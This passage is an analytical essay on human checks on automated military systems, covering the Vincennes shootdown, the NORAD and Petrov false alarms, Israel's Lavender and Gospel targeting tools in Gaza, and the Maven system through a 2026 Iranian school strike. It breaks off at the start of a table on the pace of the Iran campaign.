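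*Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) compared testimony from the crew of the USS Vincennes with the ship's data tapes.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | A new aircraft 47 miles away, sending a civilian identification code | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian code only | Announced an F-14 fighter after one device briefly showed a military code |
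| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the regional commander that they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Held fire, because they had detected no fighter radar |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Fired two missiles |

The aircraft climbed throughout. The crew's first mistake, the F-14 label, probably came from a real signal from another aircraft. The identification supervisor had pointed a code-reading device at the airport as the Airbus took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds, although it did not follow the aircraft automatically. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried a signal to the ship from a military aircraft on the runway. Aegis never attached that code to the airliner, but an operator then typed "F-14" next to the track on the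 large shared display, where the rest of the crew saw this guess alongside the system's data.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the published flight schedule for the aircraft but found no match. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was 27 minutes late. One officer also jumped up and told Captain Will Rogers that the aircraft might be an airliner. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but nobody had to resolve the doubt before the ship could fire.

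The false reports of descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from one petty officer, whose own screen showed the aircraft climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they expect. Fogarty also allows that the petty officer may simply have called out the shrinking distance, which others took for altitude, or mixed up the two numbers on the screen. Later memories add to the confusion. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the Airbus passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell to the sea.

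Rogers's main air-defence adviser could have caught the error by glancing at the console in front of him, but he passed the reports on. He later said of the people who made them, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers did not normally read his own console because he thought his operators were better trained to do so. The large display could not show altitude in real time, and Rogers was also busy with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and loose equipment around the room.

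The correct altitude might not have saved the airliner. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote in an endorsement of Fogarty's report that the last warning of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the warning probably did not decide the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

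The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, offers a rough comparison. Its operators saw that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, and some of them took it for a flight carrying pilgrims. The captain judged the aircraft no threat. But that decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for the *Sides* and the ship was not in a gunfight.

The inquiry fits poorly with both CSET's claim that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian and its treatment of the case as one of bias against automation. Crowe wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and had never been advertised as able to. There is also little sign that the crew distrusted its altitude data. They believed one another's reports and didn't check the data. A display that prominently contradicted those reports might well have persuaded them.

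Without the tapes, the crew's version might have become the official one. When Fogarty's findings appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe had first told the public the aircraft was diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet outside its normal air corridor. The aircraft had actually been climbing inside the corridor.

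### The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a massive Soviet strike appeared on its live warning displays. Displays at the Pentagon, the Pentagon's backup command post and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed the same attack. Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that it did not look like a local glitch. But one computer was feeding the displays at all four sites, so their agreement was not independent evidence of an attack.

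Defence Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, which appears in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the warning did not match the sensor data. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected nothing, and the launch-detection satellites were working normally and showed no launches. An emergency conference declared the warning false in under six minutes by Brown's account, or eight according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

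Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president. Brown wrote that no strategic nuclear forces were ever activated, whereas Kimball (2019) says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown was much closer to the events, but he also used his memo to suggest reassuring points to make to Congress and the press.

The alarms of 1980 had a different cause. A small computer that formatted NORAD's messages to other command centres should have sent zeros when there were no missiles to report. It began to insert 2s at random. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence on 3 June:

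| Time after first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC's screen showed 2 missiles, then 200. No other centre showed any |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen showed 200, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed |
| 32 minutes | The emergency conference ended, after NORAD had reported that there was no attack |
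| 33 minutes | SAC ended its alert |

Duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start because their boards showed both the computer's missile count and the sensor reports, and no sensor had detected a launch. NORAD's own screen, which received its data by another route, never showed the false missiles. Engineers installed a fix, but it failed to catch a repeat on 6 June, when displays at three command centres showed 2,000, 6 and 2,020 missiles. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC stood down after 17 minutes.

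When a good sensor detects nothing, that can be very strong evidence against an attack. Suppose the display alone leaves an officer thinking an attack is as likely as a false alarm, and the satellites would miss a real mass launch one time in 100. If the satellites detect nothing, the probability of an attack falls from 50% to about 1%. Captain Rogers had much weaker evidence. His ship had detected no fighter radar, but an F-14 could fly with its radar off. If half of all attacking F-14s did so, the lack of a radar signal would lower the probability of an attack only from 50% to 33%.

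Reports of incoming missiles could reach senior officials before the news that other sensors had detected nothing. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, recalled a story that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had told him about a phone call at three in the morning. An aide reported 250 Soviet missiles and then, in a second call, 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits the hour better, since the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The story is second-hand and its details may be unreliable, but if it is broadly right, an adviser to the president was preparing to recommend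 retaliation while the officers nearest the sensors already doubted the alarm.

### Stanislav Petrov in 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983 when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had registered on the satellites as the heat of rockets.

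In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the warning. He thought an American first strike would surely involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, and he did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars had not confirmed a launch either. However, missiles so early in their flight might still have been below the radars' horizon, so the lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than the lack of satellite detections had been in 1979.

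Petrov also said that he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. If so, the evidence alone did not settle the matter. In terms of the override threshold, he must have thought it worse to report an attack that was not happening than to miss a real one. Disagreeing with the machine had consequences for him, since by his account his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep up the logbook.

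The evidence for this case is weaker than for the other three. Much of it is what Petrov remembered years later, and the Soviet Union published no inquiry to compare it with. Petrov's job was to report, not to launch, and his superiors might have waited for the radars even if he had confirmed the attack. He may therefore not have prevented a nuclear war, though he is often credited with doing so.

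### Why some people caught the error

Lack of time alone does not explain the difference between the *Vincennes* and NORAD cases. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Officers in 1979 found serious anomalies within one minute. Rogers's adviser had the few seconds it takes to read an altitude.

NORAD and the *Vincennes* had divided the work differently. NORAD's duty officers had to compare the display with the sensors and tell everyone else how confident they were. On the *Vincennes*, the adviser was responsible for air defence but also had to report by radio on both the air and surface battles. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer into that role and left a less experienced officer in the usual air-defence post. Crist concluded that this had removed a second check on the information reaching the captain.

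Expectation of an attack mattered too. The *Vincennes* was already under fire, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the Fourth of July weekend. In the month before, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. A crew that knew this pattern would expect the next challenged aircraft to be military. But the count covered only aircraft that had already looked suspicious to somebody, and airlines had scheduled ten flights out of Bandar Abbas for that day alone. NORAD's alarms came when there was no acute crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have been jumpier if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation. But tension does not always lead officers to believe a warning.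 Petrov doubted one less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner.

NORAD could also doubt a warning at less risk than Rogers could. SAC could order crews to start their engines and cancel the order half an hour later, which protected the bombers if the attack was real and left time to check whether it was. Rogers tried to gain time too, by sending radio warnings and holding fire at 20 miles, but the aircraft kept coming closer, and he might have lost his ship by waiting another minute. He remembered the USS *Stark*, which an Iraqi aircraft had hit by mistake the year before.

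Precautions taken in response to a false alarm can be dangerous. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing for war and respond in kind, setting off a chain reaction. A Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Brown worried about the opposite danger, that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

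CSET uses the Patriot and Aegis to compare two ways of organising human control. Both systems have settings ranging from manual identification to automatic firing with a human veto. The Army favoured automatic operation and drilled its crews in routines, while the Navy had several sailors identify each aircraft and warned them that the equipment could fail. Both services had disasters, so neither approach guarantees safety, but two disasters in different wars can't show which is safer. The Navy's scepticism about its equipment didn't always lead to restraint. CSET quotes a 1991 training manual that warned crews that friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty, but also required them to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came.

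### What these cases can show about learned systems

Accident inquiries show well how a check can fail but not how often, because boards of inquiry meet after disasters and rarely study the many occasions when a crew looked twice and held fire. False alarms that end well are also hard to interpret, because the outcome may owe as much to luck as to good procedure. Brown told Carter that the 1979 alarm was reassuring overall, while Sagan sees such alarms as symptoms of a badly designed system. Both views are consistent with the fact that no war followed.

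Hindsight makes these decisions harder to judge fairly. If American missiles had arrived, Petrov's reasons would look like wishful thinking. If Flight 655 had been an F-14, the officer who suggested it was an airliner would be seen as the one who nearly lost the ship. Institutions also have an interest in how they judge themselves. Because Fogarty was a Navy officer investigating a Navy ship, his tapes are more persuasive than his finding of no negligence.

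The lesson about independent evidence also applies to learned systems, which may make it harder to follow. NORAD's officers could compare a computer's count with separate readings from the sensors. If a modern program combines satellite, radar and other data into one assessment and shows the officer only the result, the officer can't tell when the satellites have detected nothing. In a modern equivalent of the F-14 label on the *Vincennes*, an analyst's guess enters a database and may later reappear in a machine's recommendation, where it looks like confirmation.

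Learned systems are also more likely to make errors that look plausible, such as picking the wrong house on the right street. A display that shows 220 missiles as having already landed, when nothing has exploded, is obviously wrong. Engineers in 1980 could at least suspect a particular 46-cent chip, although they could not make it fail again in later tests. A model that misjudges a building may have no broken part to find. Operators also can't check whether the man in a house is a fighter by reading a console, as they can with an aircraft's altitude, because no instrument measures it.

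Reviewers of a target list should face less time pressure than Rogers did. He could not make the aircraft stop while he checked. An officer who doubts that a warehouse holds rockets can often wait for another photograph with little risk to their own side. If the officer still approves the strike within seconds, the cause is probably the length of the list or pressure from the commander.

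## Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers have described approving targets within seconds during the war in Gaza, which began after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli military denies that its targeting works this way. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists automation bias among the dangers of the software, but much of the officers' account concerns orders, limits and demands for more targets from their superiors.

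### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes structures to attack. Its algorithms search satellite images, intercepted communications and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military targets, according to Dwoskin (2024) in the Washington Post's *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, a stock of targets ready for attack. Former military chief Aviv Kochavi said that the army had at times found 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day in the 2021 war, according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*.

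Lavender gives nearly everyone in Gaza a score for how likely they are to be a militant. Human Rights Watch describes how it probably works, based on a 2023 presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer. Developers supply data about known militants and about the general population, whose status is unknown. The program finds features that the known militants share and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Being in a chat group with a known militant may raise a person's score, as may frequently changing phones or addresses, which civilians often do in a war. Officers then choose the score above which a person counts as a target.

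Where's Daddy tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm any other technical details.

People choose the training examples, the score threshold, the names to track and the number of civilian deaths to accept, and they approve each strike. Whoever changes the threshold can add thousands of names at once to a list that reviewers check one name at a time.

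### What the officers said

The most detailed account of how people used these tools is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), which +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published that April. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served during the war and used AI to generate targets.

In earlier wars, they said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to gather evidence of the person's rank, find his address and establish when he was there. After 7 October, the army decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home, but it didn't know who most of the junior members were, so it relied on Lavender for names. Four of the officers said Lavender marked about 37,000 people. One of them, whom Abraham calls B., said this was a peak and the number rose and fell with the threshold. The figure counts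 people marked, many of whom the army may never have attacked.

By this account, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. For a suspected junior militant, the only remaining check on identity was whether the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B., who could usually tell from a voice, said he spent 20 seconds on each target and contributed "zero added value as a human".

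This check could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones being used by the wrong man or boy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people are marked wrongly, and 10 of those 100 are women. However carefully the officer listens, the check removes the 10 women and leaves the 90 men and boys, so the officer's consent for those 90 is passive approval in the strict sense.

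Officers also worked under a limit on how many civilians a strike could kill. One officer said that the limit for a junior militant was 20 in the first weeks, and another said it was 15. B. said that it dropped to five after the first week and later rose again. For some senior commanders, the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths. Three officers said that, to save expensive bombs, the army attacked junior militants only with unguided ones, which could bring down a whole house.

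Software estimated how many people were in a house by reducing its prewar number of residents by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half had left, a house of 10 counted as 5. The army did not watch the house to check the estimate, and one officer recalled bombing a house where several families were hiding together. Another said that his team knew a man was at home at 8 p.m., but the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., when he had moved and two other families with children were inside.

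### What the officers could know

The officers knew their instructions and their own work firsthand, but were less able to say what lawyers and commanders did with a target afterwards or how often a strike relied on Lavender alone.

The 20-second figure appears to come from B. alone, although +972 Magazine's later article *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributes it to "intelligence officers" in general. The figure covers only the identity check. B. said that a strike still required an examination of the expected harm to civilians.

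The officers disagreed about timing. General permission to use Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks into the war, but an officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. If both are right, the mass bombing ended at about the time the army authorised the fastest way of finding junior militants, so the officers probably saw different parts of the campaign or misremembered some dates.

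If the reported 10% error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. A sample of several hundred is large enough for a reasonable estimate, but only for the list it came from, and B. said that officers lowered the threshold when the targets ran out. For example, if an initial list of 10,000 names contains 1,000 mistakes, and a lower threshold adds 5,000 weaker candidates, of whom 1,500 are mistakes, the error rate rises from 10% to about 17%. Officers may still quote the old figure. Abraham also describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so a police officer could count as correctly marked without being a lawful target.

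The officers had reason to stay anonymous, since Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission, but their anonymity means readers can't check their roles or motives. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

### The military's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) rejects the allegations. Its statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026, calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" for cross-referencing existing intelligence about militants and says that Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research. The IDF maintains that both tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error. In a separate reply to the Guardian, it denied any policy of killing tens of thousands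 of people in their homes and said that a clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided.

| | Officers interviewed by Abraham | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender's output | A score that can make a person a target | A database entry, which can't be the sole basis for an attack |
| Check on a junior militant's identity | Whether the person is a man | An analyst's independent examination, then an intelligence officer's approval |
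| Expected civilian deaths | A fixed limit, at times 15 or 20 | A separate assessment for every strike |
| Decision to strike | Near-automatic if the target passes the checks | An operational commander's judgment |

The officers Abraham interviewed said that a person approved each target but hardly checked it. That could be true even if a commander signed off at the end. The military has focused much of its response on denying that software selects targets autonomously, which the officers did not claim.

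The military mostly describes what its procedures require, and the officers describe what happened, so both accounts could be partly true if units departed from the procedures. The accounts conflict more directly over civilian deaths, because the officers describe a fixed limit for a whole class of targets, which is hard to reconcile with the separate judgment about each strike that the military describes.

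In its denial to the Guardian, the military went further and said it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. That fits poorly with the 2023 presentation, in which the head of AI at Israel's signals intelligence unit described software "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this software was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The military's statement could still be accurate if the presentation described a different tool that the military had since stopped using.

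NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* quotes an earlier military statement that describes Gospel's goal as a "complete match" between its recommendations and a person's own identifications. Such a match, like any high agreement rate, could mean either that the software is accurate or that analysts accept its recommendations uncritically.

### The Washington Post's account

Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents. Dwoskin's account supports parts of Abraham's but describes more varied practice. Vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender. The army reduced this to one when the war began. One person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male. A soldier said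 that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Some of Dwoskin's sources may also have spoken to Abraham, so the two investigations may not be fully independent.

About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. If 100 of them had spent 12-hour shifts only checking names, they could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 names in about a month. At 20 seconds a name, they would have finished in about two hours. Staffing alone therefore didn't require 20-second checks, though a decision to attack thousands of people within the first weeks might have.

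Senior commanders' intelligence reports also did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources, according to a former senior official. A commander who doesn't know which findings came from a machine can't trust them more or less than the others. Two former leaders said an internal audit had found that some Arabic-language tools misinterpreted important slang.

One soldier described a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how full the buildings were by dividing the number of people in the district, inferred from phones connecting to a nearby tower, by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, the display turned green and the case could go to a commander. The formula did not count people whose phone batteries were dead or children without phones. In a district of 1,000 residents, 250 connected phones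 would turn the display green even if each phone's owner had a child without a phone with them, which would make the true occupancy 50%.

The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made the human-led process more accurate.

### Thresholds and limits

According to The National (2024), David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that if things were going wrong in Gaza, the cause was bad human rules, not faulty machines. The limits on civilian deaths strongly support this argument. An officer whom Abraham calls A. gave the example of a house with one militant and 10 civilians. If the army bombed 100 such houses, everyone inside died, and the marked man in 10 of them was really a civilian, the strikes would kill 1,010 civilians. A perfect check on identity would cancel 10 strikes and save 110 of them. A limit of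 five civilian deaths per strike would cancel every strike and save all 1,010, but leave 90 militants alive.

The reported limits on civilian deaths were far above earlier ones. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, told Dwoskin that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The American general Peter Gersten said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero in the campaign against Islamic State.

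Commanders may also have required different levels of confidence for different targets. A former British army officer told The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that the required probability might be 95% for a low-value target but only 60% for a high-value one. This claim is second-hand and is hard to reconcile with Abraham's account, in which junior militants received the least scrutiny. Under the override threshold described earlier, a 60% requirement implies that a wrong strike is 1.5 times as bad as letting a senior commander go, while a 95% requirement implies that it is 19 times as bad as letting a junior militant go. This assumes that the scores are real probabilities, but a Lavender score of 60 need not mean that 60 out of 100 people with that score are militants.

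The software still matters. Human Rights Watch objects to its method as well as its use, because the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, while the score counts people's associations as evidence against them. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender in breach of humanitarian law. A permissive limit also does more damage when an army can apply it to thousands of names. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions, which is close to Shereshevsky's argument about the erosion of restraint.

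However, the heavy bombing began before the army reportedly authorised Lavender's lists. In the first five days, the army struck 2,687 targets and classed 1,329 of them as "power targets", such as tower blocks and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 that the army hit these to put pressure on Hamas by shocking civilians. A better check on Lavender's names would not have affected those strikes.

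### Bias, policy or pressure

Individual automation bias could explain some of the brief checks. B. said officers examined Lavender's results at first and came to rely on them after seeing that they were usually right. He also trusted the software more than a soldier who had just lost a friend: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This resembles Cummings's moral buffer. But the officers knew the reported error rate and could list typical mistakes, so they don't seem to have overestimated the system. The Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's experiments were also warier of AI advice than of human advice.

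Command policy explains B.'s behaviour more directly. One officer said the protocol was to go ahead without certainty about a particular case because the results were statistically acceptable. Another defended this, saying that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. A sceptical officer could have followed the same instructions and approved the same men as targets. If there was over-reliance, it may have been among the commanders who treated one sample as enough to justify every later list.

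Pressure to produce more targets may have led to that policy. B. said superiors shouted at his team to bring more targets, and an officer in the targeting division said its staff felt judged by how many they generated. According to Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), which relays +972's reporting, the military chief told the cabinet two days into the war that the army had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Officers can also respond to such pressure without an order. One told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed.

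Policy is the explanation for the 20-second check that best fits the published testimony, and pressure probably led to that policy. But if the rule still required one piece of human intelligence, the soldiers in the Gaza division who carried out unconfirmed attacks were breaking it. Haste, poor training or too much trust in Lavender could each explain why.

### Records that could settle the question

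The military could test these explanations against its own records, if it kept them.

| Record | Individual bias | Command policy | Pressure for numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection rates | Differ between officers under the same rule, or fall gradually as trust grows | Fall in every team when the rule changes | Fall when superiors demand more targets, under an unchanged rule |
| Review logs | Officers have time to open the evidence but skip it or discount it | Officers complete the required check and stop | Officers skip required steps on busy days |
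| Error audits | The officer had evidence of the mistake | The required check could not have revealed the mistake | Mistakes cluster on days of high demand |

The reduction from two required pieces of human intelligence to one allows a before-and-after comparison of how often analysts rejected Lavender's names. If, for example, analysts on every team had rejected 12% of names in the week before the change and 2% in the week after, the new policy would be the obvious explanation. If rejections had already been falling for months under the old rule, growing trust would be more plausible, although the software might also have improved. Auditors would have to re-examine a sample of approved names to distinguish growing trust from better software.

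The IDF's public statement contained no rejection rates, review logs or error audits as of its October 2026 update. Abraham and Dwoskin report the results of internal checks as described by their sources, without the underlying case records. The military itself may lack the data for some strikes. Abraham's sources said that, to save time, the army stopped checking whether attacks on junior militants had killed the target and how many civilians had died with him.

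## The Maven system from Somalia to the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was on an American target list, and people involved in the military's internal review reportedly said that Maven had recommended the site. By then, American forces had used some form of Maven for eight years. Accuracy figures and a study of civilian harm have been published for Maven, but not for Israel's systems. The inquiry into Minab is still secret.

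### From drone video to a targeting platform

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to train algorithms to recognise people and vehicles in drone video. In December 2017 the military deployed the algorithms to Iraq, Syria and Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws its account of these early deployments from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Google left the project in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took its place.

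Palantir's Maven Smart System put drone, radar, satellite and text feeds on one screen. "Maven" can mean either the algorithms that mark objects in images or the platform staff use to assemble target lists, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

In 2019, Maven's early algorithms contributed to a strike in the Syrian village of Barisha, according to an account by Manson that Shabibi relays. During an American special forces raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said that he and his two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

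If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so a test of object recognition would count this case as a success. The mistake was to treat the men inside as a threat, and an algorithm that finds vehicles can't establish whether they were one.

The comparison of a 20-person Maven team with the 2,000 people of 2003 concerns the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps at Fort Bragg. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) traces it to Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the American military. Whitworth also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". If 20 people reviewed them all, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Neither figure measures how many of the decisions were right, and the comparison with 2003 does not separate Maven's effect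 from that of two decades of other improvements in sensors and networks.

### Published accuracy figures

The best-known accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that, in these data, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Airwars gives the same figure for deserts like that of western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly, and adds that snow, dense foliage and decoys also cause problems.

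A Ukrainian drone developer whom Livingstone interviewed had a similar problem with automatic targeting in a different product, which missed more than half of the targets because they were camouflaged.

A single percentage leaves out how often a marked object is really a target, which a reviewer needs to know. Suppose a program searches images of 100 rocket launchers and 900 lorries, and finds 60 of the launchers. If it also marks 9 lorries as launchers, 60 of its 69 marks are right, or 87%. If it marks 90 lorries, only 60 of its 150 marks are right, or 40%. In both cases it finds 60% of the launchers, but a reviewer should trust its marks much less in the second.

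Less accurate software may still be useful because it is fast. Analysts with time for 1,000 images would identify 840 correctly at the published rate, while software that went through 10,000 would get 6,000 right and 4,000 wrong. The benefit depends on whether people can tell the correct identifications from the wrong ones.

The figures are at least two years old, and the current algorithms may well be better. They also have little bearing on Minab, where the school was already wrongly labeled as a naval base in the military's records. Nobody has reported that an algorithm misidentified the school from an image.

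### Civilian harm in Somalia

Shabibi's investigation, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia. It found that harm increased after the system arrived. The number of strikes the algorithms assisted is classified, so the investigation compares the periods before and after December 2017.

Civilian harm per strike is a better measure than the total, because the United States also carried out many more strikes in the later period. Common Dreams cites a count of 48 strikes during Barack Obama's eight years as president and 63 in 2019 alone. If one strike in 20 killed a civilian in both periods, there would be about one such strike every three years at Obama's average of six strikes a year, and about three a year at the 2019 rate. Civilian harm would rise tenfold without any change in the accuracy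 of the strikes.

Even a rise in harm per strike would not prove that Maven was the cause. The Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Looser rules let commanders attack when they are less sure who is present, which could make each strike more dangerous whatever software they use. Colin Carroll, who led the work of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. The rules and the software might also have had a combined effect, if Maven supplied extra targets that the old rules had put off limits.

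Record-keeping is another problem, because different organisations may search harder or count differently. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, much of the information about strikes before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which had gathered it over nine years. Airwars estimates that declared or likely American actions have killed between 91 and 167 civilians in Somalia since 2007, and with a range that wide, a moderate rise or fall could go undetected.

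Official figures are of little help in judging whether civilian casualties changed after Maven arrived. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations, a woman and a child who died in a strike on 1 April 2018. The strike came after Maven's arrival, but a single strike can't show a trend. The command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded.

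The Somali evidence gives reasonable grounds to doubt that Maven has been shown to protect civilians, but it is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the additional deaths. A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. This would require knowing which strikes used Maven.

### A death nobody can attribute

The military itself may not know. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three people at an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify targets. Airwars describes this as the first such public statement about particular American strikes.

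One of the strikes hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence.

Airwars asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first, because if there is no record of whether AI was used, the lack of any indication doesn't show that it wasn't.

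Al-Rawi's death may have had nothing to do with Maven. The algorithm could have marked the car correctly, and the blast could have killed a bystander. But a military that can't say which strikes its software influenced can't calculate how often it contributes to civilian deaths. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the targeting technology.

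### The pace of the Iran campaign

By the time of the war with Iran, Maven was central to American operations. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven as combining sensor data, identifying the unit best placed to strike a given target, and proposing how to attack and with which munitions.

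The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Maven suggested targets during planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. These functions matter most for Minab because they come before human approval.

The published counts of targets hit give a rough idea of the pace.

| Period from 28 February | Targets hit | Average per day |
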